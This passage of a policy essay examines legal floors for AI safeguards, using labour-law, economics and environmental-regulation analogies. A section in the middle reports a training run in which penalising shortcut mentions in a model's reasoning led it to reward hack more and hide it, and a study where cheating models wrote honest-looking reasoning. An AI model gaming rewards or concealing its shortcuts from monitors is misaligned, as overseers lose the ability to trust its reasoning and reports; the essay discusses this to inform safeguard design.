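Part 3 limits the use itself, so it would apply whichever company supplied the model. An "any lawful use" term would no longer permit an attack without human approval, because such an attack would be unlawful, and xAI could not win a contract by offering to allow it. Elected legislators would also have set the limit, which answers the argument from democratic authority. The wording would be hard to agree on, because Congress would have to decide whether a commander who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute has approved each attack. A president might also argue that the limit intrudes on the powers of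 the commander-in-chief.

Part 1 would be easier to pass because it does not specify which uses are acceptable. But it protects the public only if some supplier is willing to refuse the sale, and only while the government needs that supplier's product.

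## How to tell whether an agreement strengthens a safeguard

A one-way rule requires someone to decide whether an agreement strengthens or weakens a statutory safeguard. That is easy when the agreement changes a single number, such as a deadline. But negotiated agreements often change several terms at once, because each side makes concessions in return for others. Labour courts have judged such exchanges for decades, because the favour principle depends on which terms are better for the worker.

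Even in employment law, it can be hard to judge which terms are better for the worker. Waas asks whether a shorter working week with correspondingly lower pay is better than a longer week with higher pay. Ratti gives the example of a long notice period, which helps a worker whose employer wants to end the contract but hinders one who wants to leave.

### Three ways to compare

Suppose a collective agreement gives 30 days' holiday and 14 euros an hour, while a worker's contract gives 25 days and 16 euros. Courts can compare the two term by term, as whole packages, or by groups of related terms.

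If the court compares term by term, the worker gets 30 days and 16 euros, a combination that neither document offered. According to Ratti, French courts use this method when a collective agreement departs from a statute, and they look at the individual employee's situation. This method protects workers most but leaves almost no room to trade one term for another. An employer who offers higher pay in exchange for a shorter holiday has to provide both the higher pay and the full holiday, so other employers may not make such an offer.

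Spain's Workers' Statute requires comparing the packages as a whole, counting anything measurable over a year. For someone who works 1,700 hours a year, the extra two euros an hour are worth 3,400 euros. Five eight-hour days of holiday are worth 640 euros at the higher wage. The contract therefore applies, and the worker gets 25 days of holiday and 16 euros an hour. This method lets the parties trade any term for any other as long as the total improves, but it works well only if every term has a price.

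German and Austrian courts compare groups of related terms. An employer may offset a worse term with a better one in the same group, but not with one from another group, so the outcome depends heavily on which terms the court groups together.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *5 AZR 551/17* (2018) concerned a German service technician whose contract preserved Deutsche Telekom's collective agreements as they stood in June 2007. The company that took over his job that month had its own agreements with his union. He claimed two benefits from the Telekom agreements: paid time off to make up for Christmas Eve and New Year's Eve, and 4.19 minutes of rest in every working hour. The rest time he claimed came to nearly 480 hours over a little more than four years.

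The court grouped both benefits with hours and pay because they affected how much work he owed for his money. He had worked longer under the newer agreements but earned considerably more every year. The older terms were therefore not clearly better as a group, and he lost.

### The Burda decision

The same court had set a limit on exchanges in 1999, in a case about the printing company Burda Druck. Eurofound's *Court acknowledges unions' right to bring cases against companies* (1999) describes the arrangement that Burda's management and works council made in 1996. Employees would work 39 hours a week instead of the 35 in the industry's collective agreement, with two of the extra hours unpaid and the other two paid without an overtime bonus. Bonuses for night, Sunday and holiday work would also fall. In return, the company guaranteed jobs until the end of 2000. The company said more than 95%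 of its roughly 1,200 employees were ready to accept.

The media workers' union sued. Burda argued that keeping a job is always better for a worker than losing it. The judges replied that comparing job security with hours and pay was like comparing "apples with pears", and that the favour principle covers only comparable subjects. The German weekly Jungle World reported that the judges also reasoned that only unions and employers, not a court, could say whether money or a job was worth more.

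The judges did not decide whether the industry agreement bound Burda at all. The company had become independent of its parent in 1995 and said it had never joined the employers' association, so they sent that question back to a lower court.

Germany's main employers' confederation called the ruling unrealistic at a time of high unemployment and said it made such arrangements nearly impossible. Although the employees knew what they were giving up, if an employer could promise not to dismiss people in exchange for terms below the minimum, it could obtain those terms by threatening dismissals. The minimum would then give the least protection to workers who were afraid of losing their jobs.

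Burda would also have lost on hours and pay under a term-by-term comparison. Under a whole-package comparison, the company could have won if the judges had valued about four years of job security highly enough.

### One AI agreement, three outcomes

Suppose a statute requires ten days of outside testing before a developer releases a model. It also requires the developer to keep, for 12 months, logs of what the model did for each user. A bank and a developer agree on 20 days of testing but only six months of logs. Testing can find faults before release, while logs help investigators work out what went wrong afterwards.

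Term by term, the stricter figure applies to each duty:

testing = max(10, 20) = 20 days;

logs = max(12, 6) = 12 months.

A court needs a common scale, such as expected harm, to compare the whole packages. Suppose that under the statute's terms a serious incident has a 1% chance of happening and would do $100 million of harm, so the expected loss is $1 million. The agreement's extra testing cuts the chance to 0.7%, but with its shorter logs investigators take longer to find the cause, so each incident does more harm. If the harm rises to $130 million, the expected loss is $910,000 and the agreement is better than the statute. If it rises to $150 million, the expected loss is $1.05 million and the agreement is worse. The agreement is better only if the harm stays below about $143 million, and nobody could estimate the harm that closely.

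Under the group method, the result depends on whether testing and logs belong together. If the court treats testing before release and investigation afterwards as separate groups, the result is the same as in a term-by-term comparison. If it puts them in one group, it can't be sure that the exchange is an improvement. When in doubt, German courts leave the collective agreement in place. By analogy, the statute's terms would apply to both duties, and the bank would lose its extra testing.

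| Method | Outside testing | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Term by term | 20 days | 12 months |
| Whole package, if the court finds it better | 20 days | 6 months |
| Whole package, if the court finds it worse | 10 days | 12 months |
| Groups, with testing and logs apart | 20 days | 12 months |
| Groups, with testing and logs together | 10 days | 12 months |

A statute should therefore specify the method of comparison. The model clause proposed earlier voids a term "to the extent that" it narrows a statutory duty, which amounts to a term-by-term comparison.

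That is probably the right default for catastrophic risk. Burda's employees were giving up their own pay and free time, so their consent mattered. The bank would be giving up logs that might protect strangers, who have not agreed to the trade. The method also has less of a drawback here than in labour law, where employers and workers can't easily settle a trade in money because pay is one of the things the law protects. A bank that wants 20 days of testing can pay more for the model instead of giving up logs.

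Some mixed agreements are also easier to judge than they look. Suppose a statute requires developers to report every serious incident within 72 hours, and a contract shortens the deadline to 24 hours but covers only security breaches. If a court applies the stricter deadline to each incident, the developer has 24 hours to report a breach and 72 hours to report any other serious incident.

The result of the comparison can also depend on when it is made. An agreement that limits log retention to six months but adds a week of testing would look reckless after an accident whose cause lay eight months in the past, but it might look wise after an accident that the extra week of testing would have prevented. The Bundesarbeitsgericht compares the rules themselves rather than their results in the individual case, so the parties can judge on the day they sign whether their agreement is valid.

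### Why AI safeguards are harder to rank than wages

A higher wage for the same hours is better for the worker. Changes to AI safeguards are harder to judge because the safeguards protect different people from different dangers, and making one stricter can weaken another.

Monitoring can conflict with privacy. A hospital may want a developer to delete its logs after 30 days because they contain patients' details, which a thief could steal. An investigator would want to keep them for years. If the bank's logs contain customers' financial records, the agreement to halve the storage period might protect those customers better than the statute does.

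Disclosure can conflict with security. Suppose a developer promises 5,000 customers full details of any newly discovered flaw within 24 hours. A single leak could reveal the flaw to attackers before the developer has fixed it. A shorter deadline is the easiest case for a one-way rule, but even that clearly strengthens the safeguard only if the first report can leave out details that would help an attacker.

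A model that refuses every question about malicious software hinders criminals, but it also hinders the staff who protect a power company's network. Google Cloud lists a "Cyber Permissive" version of its Gemini 4 Argon model alongside the standard one. A power company might use a more permissive model to find holes in its own systems, which would make everyone who depends on its electricity safer. But if a court counted refusals, a contract for that model would probably look weaker.

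### A penalty that hid the problem

A measure can also look stricter but make a model less safe. Much of AI models' training rewards them for completing tasks, and some learn to earn the reward without doing the work. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change the test that checks the repair. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of such cheating.

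*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related words appeared in the model's reasoning. But features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

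If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were 126 by the end. Of these, the number the model took silently rose from about 11 to about 46.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar effect from a different penalty, one for drifting too far from the original model. Models trained with it still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

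Suppose a bank's contract required the developer to penalise any hint of cheating in a model's reasoning. If the statute had no such control, a judge would probably uphold the term as an extra safeguard. But the term could make a statutory duty to monitor the model much less useful, because the model might learn to cheat without revealing it in the reasoning that the monitor reads.

### Ways to make the comparison easier

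The simplest remedy is to limit the one-way rule to duties that a court can measure, and to state which direction counts as stricter. American health-privacy law does much of this. Its federal rule generally leaves state laws in force where they are "more stringent", and the definition in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, sets separate tests for different duties. For record-keeping, a state law is stricter if it requires more detailed records or longer storage. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) page *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"* also counts a law as stricter if it gives patients faster access to their medical records. For anything not on the list, the test is which law gives the individual more privacy, which brings back some of the original difficulty.

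An AI statute could likewise provide that shorter reporting deadlines and more days of outside testing count as stricter. It could set a range for how long logs are kept, such as 12 months to three years, because keeping them too long also does harm. But 20 days of testing by a careless tester may reveal less than ten by a good one, so the statute would also have to say who is qualified to test, perhaps by requiring licensed auditors.

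Another remedy is to judge a safeguard by its results. A statute might require that expert testers get a model to help with a cyberattack in no more than 5% of attempts. An agreement that lowered the limit to 2% would be stronger on that measure, and the developer could choose how to meet the limit. But a model that refused every request would pass, so the statute would also need to limit refusals of legitimate work.

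Results are a poor guide to the rarest dangers. Suppose the law required a developer to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in a thousand. To show this with 95% confidence from its safety record alone, the developer would need n years without a catastrophe, where

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05.

The answer is about 3,000 years. A regulator would have to rely on indirect measures such as test scores, which can mislead. In Google's training run, a count of the words related to shortcuts would have shown a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

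A legislature could also name a body to decide whether an exchange is acceptable. In the Burda case, the judges left the choice between money and jobs to unions and employers, who represent the people affected. Nobody bargains for the future victims of an AI catastrophe, so a regulator would have to decide. It could review the bank's exchange of logs for testing and publish its reasons before the contract took effect. New York's AI office already has a related power over reporting standards.

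If no regulator applies the definition, companies have to wait for a lawsuit to learn whether their agreement meets it. On a web page archived in 2008, HHS declined to decide whether particular state laws were more stringent than its own rule. But a regulator that can approve good exchanges can also approve bad ones, especially if it has few experts and the companies supply most of the evidence. It would be safer to let the regulator approve exchanges only between duties that the statute lists as related, and to keep the statutory terms in force until it approves an exchange.

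Finally, the law can specify who loses when the evidence is unclear. In Germany, a contract term displaces the collective agreement only if it is better beyond doubt, so whoever relies on the term loses if there is doubt. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that wanted shorter logs would have to show that extra testing made up for them. This rule is easy to apply and puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds most of the evidence. But it favours the safeguard the legislature originally wrote, even over a new method that is better but not yet proven.

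That drawback is smaller if the burden of proof applies only to agreements that trade one safeguard for another. An agreement for 20 days of testing and the full 12 months of logs weakens neither safeguard, so the developer should not have to prove anything. Anyone who thinks an added term does harm, as the bank's penalty on reasoning might, should have to produce evidence like Google's. Many safeguards above the minimum, including a 24-hour notice clause, add protection without weakening another safeguard, so courts would not often have to weigh one against another.

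### Which duties suit a one-way rule

Reporting deadlines suit the rule best, as long as a developer can withhold dangerous details until it has fixed the fault. A minimum number of days of outside testing also works well, since more testing rarely does harm and a customer can pay for it. A maximum interval between tests is a little less suitable, because frequent tests can be rushed. Bans on silencing people who report dangers to the authorities are simpler still, because a court only has to decide whether a contract silences them.

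The rule suits log storage and public disclosure only within limits that protect competing interests. A contract could then require anything within those limits, but nobody could assume that the longest storage period or the fullest publication is automatically the safest.

The rule works badly for refusal policies, monitoring methods and training methods. The safer choice depends on who is using the model and the threat they face, and new experiments can change which choice is safer within months. A regulator that can revise its standards is better placed to set minimums for these than a court asking which contract sounds stricter. Ordinary contract law could govern a bank's demand for more refusals or a new training penalty, and the demand would fail only if it kept the developer from meeting the regulator's standard.

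## Whether legal minimums raise or lower effort above them

A one-way rule lets a developer exceed the legal minimum but does not require it to. Supporters of floors expect careful companies to keep improving after the law has forced the others to catch up. Critics expect companies to settle at the minimum because anything more costs money. Economic theory can support either prediction, depending on how companies compete and what they expect the regulator to do next.

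### Why a leader might improve further

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) contains the best-known model on the supporters' side. In it, companies first pay to develop a product of a chosen quality and then compete on price. They choose different qualities because identical products could compete only on price. A legal minimum forces the company with the lower-quality product to improve it, which makes the two products closer substitutes and intensifies price competition. The other company then raises its own quality to restore some of the difference, even though it already met the standard.

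A simple version of the model shows how small the leader's response can be. Suppose a buyer gains t × quality − price, where t is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across buyers, and the cost of developing a product rises with the square of its quality. If r is the laggard's quality divided by the leader's, the leader's best choice of quality is proportional to

(4 − 3r + 2r²) / (4 − r)³,

which rises with r. With no law, if the leader's quality is 100, the laggard's is about 19. If the law requires 30, the laggard moves to 30 and the leader to about 102. The leader also cuts its price by about 8%, and its profit falls by about a fifth.

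In this version the minimum does not reduce the leader's effort, but almost all the improvement comes from the laggard. The fall in profit also shows why a careful company might oppose a minimum it already meets.

The result depends on how companies compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that a mild standard lowers total welfare if companies choose how much to sell instead of what price to charge. In a three-firm model of the same kind, Pezzino found that a standard raises average quality but lowers domestic welfare if all the firms are domestic. Frontier developers could be competing on either price or quantity, since they can change prices overnight but commit years ahead to data centres, which limit how much they can sell. A loss of welfare within the market might still be worth accepting if the standard prevented enough harm outside it.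 Ronnen similarly argues that the case for a minimum is stronger for products that benefit people other than the buyer, such as safety equipment.

All this assumes that buyers can recognise quality and will pay for it. That is plausible when a bank is buying security for its own data, but much less so for safeguards that mainly protect outsiders. The model therefore gives the least reason to expect extra effort on catastrophic risks.

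It also assumes that everyone obeys the standard. *Minimum quality standard regulation* cites estimates that about 20% of American child-care centres broke the rules and that 27% of California's nursing homes fell short of minimum staffing levels. If a careless developer ignores the minimum, the careful one doesn't face a stronger competitor that it has to outdo.

### The ratchet effect

Ronnen's companies face a fixed standard. In practice, regulators often look at what the best companies are doing and then require it of everyone. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed this problem in economic planning, where a factory that beats its target this year is likely to get a higher target next year, so its managers have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It is unrelated to the similarly named rule that a contract may not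 weaken a legal safeguard.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10 a year and brings in 14 a year from customers who prefer it, as long as no competitor offers it too. The developer is deciding whether to offer it for two years.

| What happens in year two | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard remains voluntary and distinctive | +4 | +4 | +8 |
| The regulator makes it compulsory for everyone and the premium vanishes | +4 | −10 | −6 |
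| The same, but competitors' higher costs bring the developer 12 | +4 | +2 | +6 |

A developer that expects the second outcome will hold back. If it thinks that introducing the safeguard has a probability p of prompting the rule, its expected gain is

8(1 − p) − 6p = 8 − 14p,

so it will go ahead only if p is below about 57%.

The developer holds back only because its own conduct might prompt the regulator to adopt the rule. If the regulator were going to require the safeguard anyway, a developer that waited would lose 10 in year two, while one that started early would lose only 6 overall. A single paper mill among hundreds has little influence on the next standard, but a regulator overseeing five frontier developers might base its next rule on what any one of them does. The small number of companies therefore makes the ratchet effect more likely in AI than in most industries.

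The example also assumes that no developer can raise its prices to cover the new cost. If the developer could recover 6 of the 10 from customers, it would break even.

In the third case, a developer has no reason to hold back, but it won't necessarily lobby for the rule. If it could keep its premium without the rule, it would earn 4 in year two instead of 2. It will lobby if it expects competitors to copy the safeguard soon, because it would then lose the premium anyway but still earn 2 under the rule. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes both strategies in the chemical industry. DuPont improved its environmental performance and encouraged regulations that raised its rivals' costs, while the industry's trade association used voluntary improvements to discourage new regulation.

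Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which workers held back because they expected employers to respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. The effect nearly disappeared when the experimenters added labour-market competition, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. This remedy is of limited use in AI regulation, because a developer that sells throughout the United States can't easily choose another regulator the way a worker can look for another employer.

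SB 53 gives developers little reason to hold back from making strict voluntary promises, because it requires frameworks without setting how strict they must be. If a developer had already promised four weeks of outside testing, the law did not make four weeks the minimum for that developer or its competitors. Developers would have a much stronger incentive to hold back if the state copied the strictest promise it could find into law.

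A regulator that wanted to copy good safeguards could promise to leave each new one voluntary for three years. The developer in the example would earn 12 before facing its first annual cost of 10. The drawback for the public is that other developers could omit the safeguard for three more years.

### Paper mills already within their limits

The strongest field evidence that legal minimums can raise effort above them comes from water pollution. In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2008) followed 251 large American paper mills in 28 states from 1990 to 2004, excluding 1997. Each month, the mills reported their discharges of suspended solids and of waste that depletes oxygen in the water. On average, they discharged 31% of the permitted solids and 38% of the permitted oxygen-depleting waste, and only about 1% of mills broke a limit in a typical month.

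State regulators issued 39 fines for these pollutants over the period, averaging about $32,700. In the year after a fine, discharges in the same state fell by about 7%, and most of the fall came from mills that were already within their limits. Mills that the regulator had not fined also cut their discharges. Shimshack and Ward compared each mill with its own usual performance and allowed for seasons and long-term trends. When they assigned the fines to mills at random as a check, the effect disappeared.

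Mills improved partly because they can't fully control their discharges. Many treat waste with microorganisms, which work less well when the temperature or acidity changes. About half of the violations for oxygen-depleting waste came from mills that normally discharged less than half the permitted amount. A mill that aims for discharge z therefore risks a fine even if z is well below the limit. The expected cost of aiming slightly higher is

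P × F′(z),

where P is the chance that the regulator will fine a violation and F′(z) is how fast the expected penalty rises with z. When another mill in the state is fined, managers raise their estimate of P and allow themselves a larger margin. The two pollutants also share treatment equipment, so a mill that worries about one often reduces both.

Some AI duties lead developers to aim above the legal minimum because they can't be sure of meeting it exactly. Suppose a developer must report incidents within 72 hours, but its investigations can run up to 24 hours late. To be safe, it has to plan to report within 48. Seeing a competitor fined might persuade it to plan on 36. But if the law requires a published framework or ten days of testing, the developer fully controls whether it complies, so it gains no protection from publishing two frameworks or testing for 12 days.

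The mills could also learn from regular measurements and occasional fines, while developers so far have neither for catastrophic risk. Shimshack and Ward also don't explain why the mills' discharges were so low in ordinary years. Their study shows that enforcing an existing limit encourages extra effort, but not that passing one does.

### A minimum wage that changed what workers asked for

A minimum can also affect companies indirectly, by changing what people are willing to accept from them. *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages* (Falk, Fehr and Zehnder, 2006) reports on ten laboratory sessions in Zurich with 240 students. In each session, six students acted as employers and 18 as workers. In each round, an employer offered a single wage to up to three workers, and each worker stated in advance the lowest wage they would take.

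In five sessions, the students played 15 rounds with no minimum wage and then 15 with a minimum of 220 points. The average wage rose from 188 to 238. Before the minimum, 92% of wages were below 220. Afterwards, 7% were exactly 220 and 93% were higher. Employers paid more than the law required because many workers now refused 220, which had once looked generous but now looked like the least an employer could legally pay. Before the minimum, at most 9% of the lowest wages workers said they would accept were above 220, compared with 49% once it was in place.

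The other five sessions began with the minimum and then removed it. The average wage fell only to 213, which was 25 points higher than in sessions with different students who had not yet experienced a minimum. In two further sessions, the experimenters announced 220 as a guideline that employers could ignore. Average wages rose by 31 points, compared with 50 under the binding minimum, but almost no worker held out for more than 220.

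Falk and colleagues also report contrary evidence. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, workers made less effort for the same wage when there was a legal minimum, perhaps because they no longer saw the wage as generous. Studies of the British minimum wage found no rise in pay above it, although several studies elsewhere found one.

A 72-hour reporting law could affect a bank in a similar way. The bank might start to see 72 hours as the worst offer the law allows and insist on 24. The workers in the experiment knew what they were being offered and could refuse it, and the same is true of a bank negotiating a reporting deadline. But people who might die in an AI catastrophe have no offer to refuse. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that a minimum would improve terms that customers care about, and very little evidence about other safeguards.

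### A chemical industry code without penalties

Companies in the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme promised to exceed the law but faced no penalty for failing. The industry's trade association created the programme in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets for reducing pollution and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

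King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the programme with non-members using data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Members started out dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business. In one statistical model they also improved more slowly. In another, which compared each company only with itself, joining or leaving made no significant difference. The industry as a whole cut its emissions, weighted by toxicity, by nearly half, but the faster improvement after 1990 came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox concluded that some companies had probably joined for the reputation without doing the work.

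Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that affect pollution. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox had not dealt with this properly, and that King and Lenox's second model relied on the few plants that changed membership status. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), used data on 3,278 plants and tried to correct for companies' reasons for joining. The result was worse for the programme, with members' plants producing 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, while pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4% a year.

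But the same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66, which would be about 15% from the same starting point. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods suggest that the programme helped.

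One likely reason for the difference is who suffers. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its staff, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. By this logic, a voluntary code might do a fair amount to prevent AI failures that would hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model, but less to prevent a model from helping a stranger commit a crime.

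King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which inspected the plants itself and ordered one to shut down. King's later article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), says effective programmes rely on pressure from government or campaign groups and often use third parties to check compliance. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005.

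Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, so it is easier to notice which ones are falling behind on safety. But regulation shielded nuclear companies from much of the competition that AI developers face, so an AI developer that helps a rival become safer may also be helping it win customers.

None of these studies compares a statutory minimum with no minimum. Responsible Care's members all had legal limits to meet, and the programme was meant to take them beyond those limits. Its record is better evidence against relying on unenforced promises to exceed a floor than against the floor itself.

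### What AI developers have disclosed so far

Early evidence from AI is too limited to show whether legal minimums encourage extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said in February that it was too soon to assess in detail how SB 53 and the EU's rules would affect companies' risk management.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose about their models, compared companies that had signed the EU's code of practice with those that had not. It concluded that EU policy had made "minimal impact" on transparency so far, because the EU was not yet enforcing penalties and the code appeared halfway through the scoring. A gap between the two groups would be weak evidence that the code increased transparency, since companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

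The index also suggests how the code might lead companies to exceed their duties. The code asks signatories to consider publishing some of the information they must document, although it can't require them to. A company might publish to please the regulator that will later judge its compliance. This would give the company a safety margin, in the paper-mill study's sense of the term.

There is also concern that legal minimums could lower effort above them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a list of facts for developers to publish about models they use only inside the company, in the hope that lawmakers will draw on it. The paper acknowledges that developers could treat any such list as "a ceiling rather than a floor", and tries to prevent this by stating that the list is incomplete. That statement is easy to include, but it gives companies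 no new reason to disclose more.

Penalties for breaking disclosure laws also differ greatly. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the EU's AI Act with a California law on disclosing training data. The Act's fines rise with turnover, so a company with a turnover of $10 billion could owe up to $300 million for breaking its transparency rules. California would probably rely on the modest penalties in its unfair competition law, though private parties can also sue. If fear of penalties leads companies to leave a margin above the legal minimum, the effect should be easier to find in Europe.

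Public records allow some comparisons. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines the Act's influence on the documents developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. A similar study of SB 53 could compare developers above the act's revenue threshold with those below it, before and after the act's main duties began on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). It could count only disclosures that the act does not require. If the larger companies added an average of five such disclosures and the smaller ones added three, the estimated effect would be two more disclosures per company.

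With so few companies, such an estimate would be fragile. In a group of five large developers, one company that added ten disclosures for its own reasons would raise the group's average by two, enough to produce the whole effect. The timing is also a problem, because the EU's code took effect only months before SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack followed in July. OpenAI's strictest new controls came after that attack, but anyone who compared only 2025 with 2026 would probably have attributed them to the law.

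## Whether one-way rules last, and whether they should

A one-way rule stops the parties to a contract from weakening a safeguard, but the legislature can add exceptions later. Several countries that adopted the favour principle have added many.

### Who labour law lets go lower

France has gone furthest in loosening one-way rules. Before 2016, the unions and employers of an industry could agree on an overtime premium and forbid individual companies to pay less. A law passed that year gave company agreements priority over industry ones on working time, so a company agreement can now set a premium as low as 10%. Someone who earns 14 euros an hour and works four hours of overtime a week would get 70 euros for those hours with a 25% premium and 61.60 euros with 10%.

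In 2017 President Macron's government extended this priority to every subject that the Labour Code does not reserve for sector agreements. Ratti counts 13 reserved subjects, including pay and gender equality. The government also created a type of company agreement that can cut an employee's contractual pay or change their hours. An employee who refuses the change can lose their job.

The main safeguard is a vote. A company agreement must be signed by unions that won more than half the votes in workplace elections, or unions with at least 30% can ask the staff to approve it. In firms with fewer than 11 employees, the employer can write the text itself and needs the approval of two-thirds of the staff, which is a much weaker check than a union's signature.

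The official committee evaluating the 2017 reforms reported in 2021 that companies were signing more agreements, but it found few signs that they had rushed to undercut their sectors. The pandemic disrupted bargaining for much of the period, so this is weak evidence of what companies would do in normal times.

Germany lets unions and employers' associations decide, through "opening clauses" in their collective agreements, when a company may go below the agreed terms. In 2004 the metalworking industry adopted a broad clause at Pforzheim, under which a struggling company can negotiate longer hours or lower pay for a limited time. The union must agree, and it usually asks to see the company's accounts and demands a promise to protect jobs. Burda's management made much the same deal with its works council, but without the union's consent.

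In Britain, an employer may not make anyone work more than 48 hours a week on average unless the worker opts out in writing. The worker can cancel the opt-out with seven days' notice, or up to three months' if the agreement requires it, and the employer may not punish anyone who refuses to sign. In 2003, however, the European Commission found that British employers commonly presented the opt-out together with the employment contract. It is hard for a new recruit who wants the job to refuse the opt-out in that situation.

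Governments made most of these exceptions under economic pressure. Ratti cites Eurofound's finding that governments weakened the favour principle in reforms responding to the financial crisis. In 2011 Italy let company agreements set terms below those in both sector agreements and statutes on a list of subjects, including fixed-term contracts and some consequences of dismissal. An exception can be temporary. Spain gave company agreements priority on basic pay in 2012, then took it away in 2021 after critics complained that companies were competing by cutting wages.

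AI law is likely to face similar pressure when a rival company or country pulls ahead. The German exception is the safest model for AI law because the organisation that can refuse represents the people who would lose out. The British exception would be the worst model, because a bank might give up a safeguard as readily as a recruit signs an opt-out, and most of the people at risk would not be parties to the contract.

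### A lock on the regulator

Some statutes also bind the agency that sets the standard. Under an anti-backsliding rule in US energy law, the Energy Department may tighten its efficiency standards for household appliances but not weaken them.

The leading case concerned the minimum efficiency rating for central air conditioners. In January 2001, in its last days, the Clinton administration raised the minimum from 10 to 13, with manufacturers due to comply in 2006. The Bush administration postponed the rule and in 2002 lowered the new minimum to 12. A unit rated 13 uses about 8% less electricity than one rated 12 for the same cooling.

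The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued along with several states and consumer groups, and in *NRDC v. Abraham* (2004) a federal appeals court restored the stricter standard. The department had argued that it could still change the standard because it had not yet taken effect. The court held that the department lost that freedom when it published the rule. Otherwise the department could have revised the figure at any time in the next five years, and manufacturers would not have known which machines to design.

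The Trump administration has looked for ways around the clause. In May 2025 the Energy Department announced 47 deregulatory actions, many aimed at appliance standards. For some products, including air cleaners, it proposed to withdraw its earlier decision to regulate them, which would remove the standard without setting a lower one.

The clause binds the department but not Congress. In the same month, President Trump signed four resolutions cancelling recent rules on appliances and commercial equipment, including a standard for tankless gas water heaters. Congress passed them under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets a simple majority in each house cancel a recent federal rule if the president signs the resolution or Congress overrides a veto. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law, so the department cannot restore the stricter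 rules on its own.

### California's cars

California's power to set car emission standards has proved even less secure. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive that bar for California unless the state fails one of a few tests. One test is whether its standards, overall, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. Other states may copy California's standards.

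The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gases in 2008, granted it in 2009, withdrew a later one in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In December 2024 it approved a rule that would require all new cars sold in the state to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid models by 2035.

Congress cancelled that waiver and two waivers for trucks in 2025, again under the Congressional Review Act. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had advised that waivers were not rules and so fell outside the act. The Senate still voted 51 to 44 to cancel the car waiver. Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

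Older waivers are at risk too. EESI's *Congressional Round-Up* (2026) reports that Representative Harriet Hageman introduced a resolution against the 2009 waiver in July 2026. The review period starts only when an agency submits a rule to Congress, so a 17-year-old waiver can still be challenged if the agency has only just submitted it.

A state that needs federal permission to exceed a federal standard can lose that permission without any change to the statute. An AI law that let states go further only with a federal agency's approval would have this weakness. A savings clause that protects stricter state laws directly would be harder to undo, since repealing it would normally take 60 Senate votes.

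### When a lock is worth having

The case for entrenching a safeguard is that the pressure to drop it is often strongest when the public needs it most. Developers pay for testing now and know the cost, while the people it protects don't know that they are the ones who will benefit, so they won't lobby to keep it. Entrenchment also helps companies that comply early, because a later government can't repeal the rule and reward those that waited.

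The case against one-way rules is that legislators make mistakes and facts change. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late leaves society exposed. One-way rules make the risk of entrenchment worse. They may also lead regulators to set standards low at the start, since they can never lower them later.

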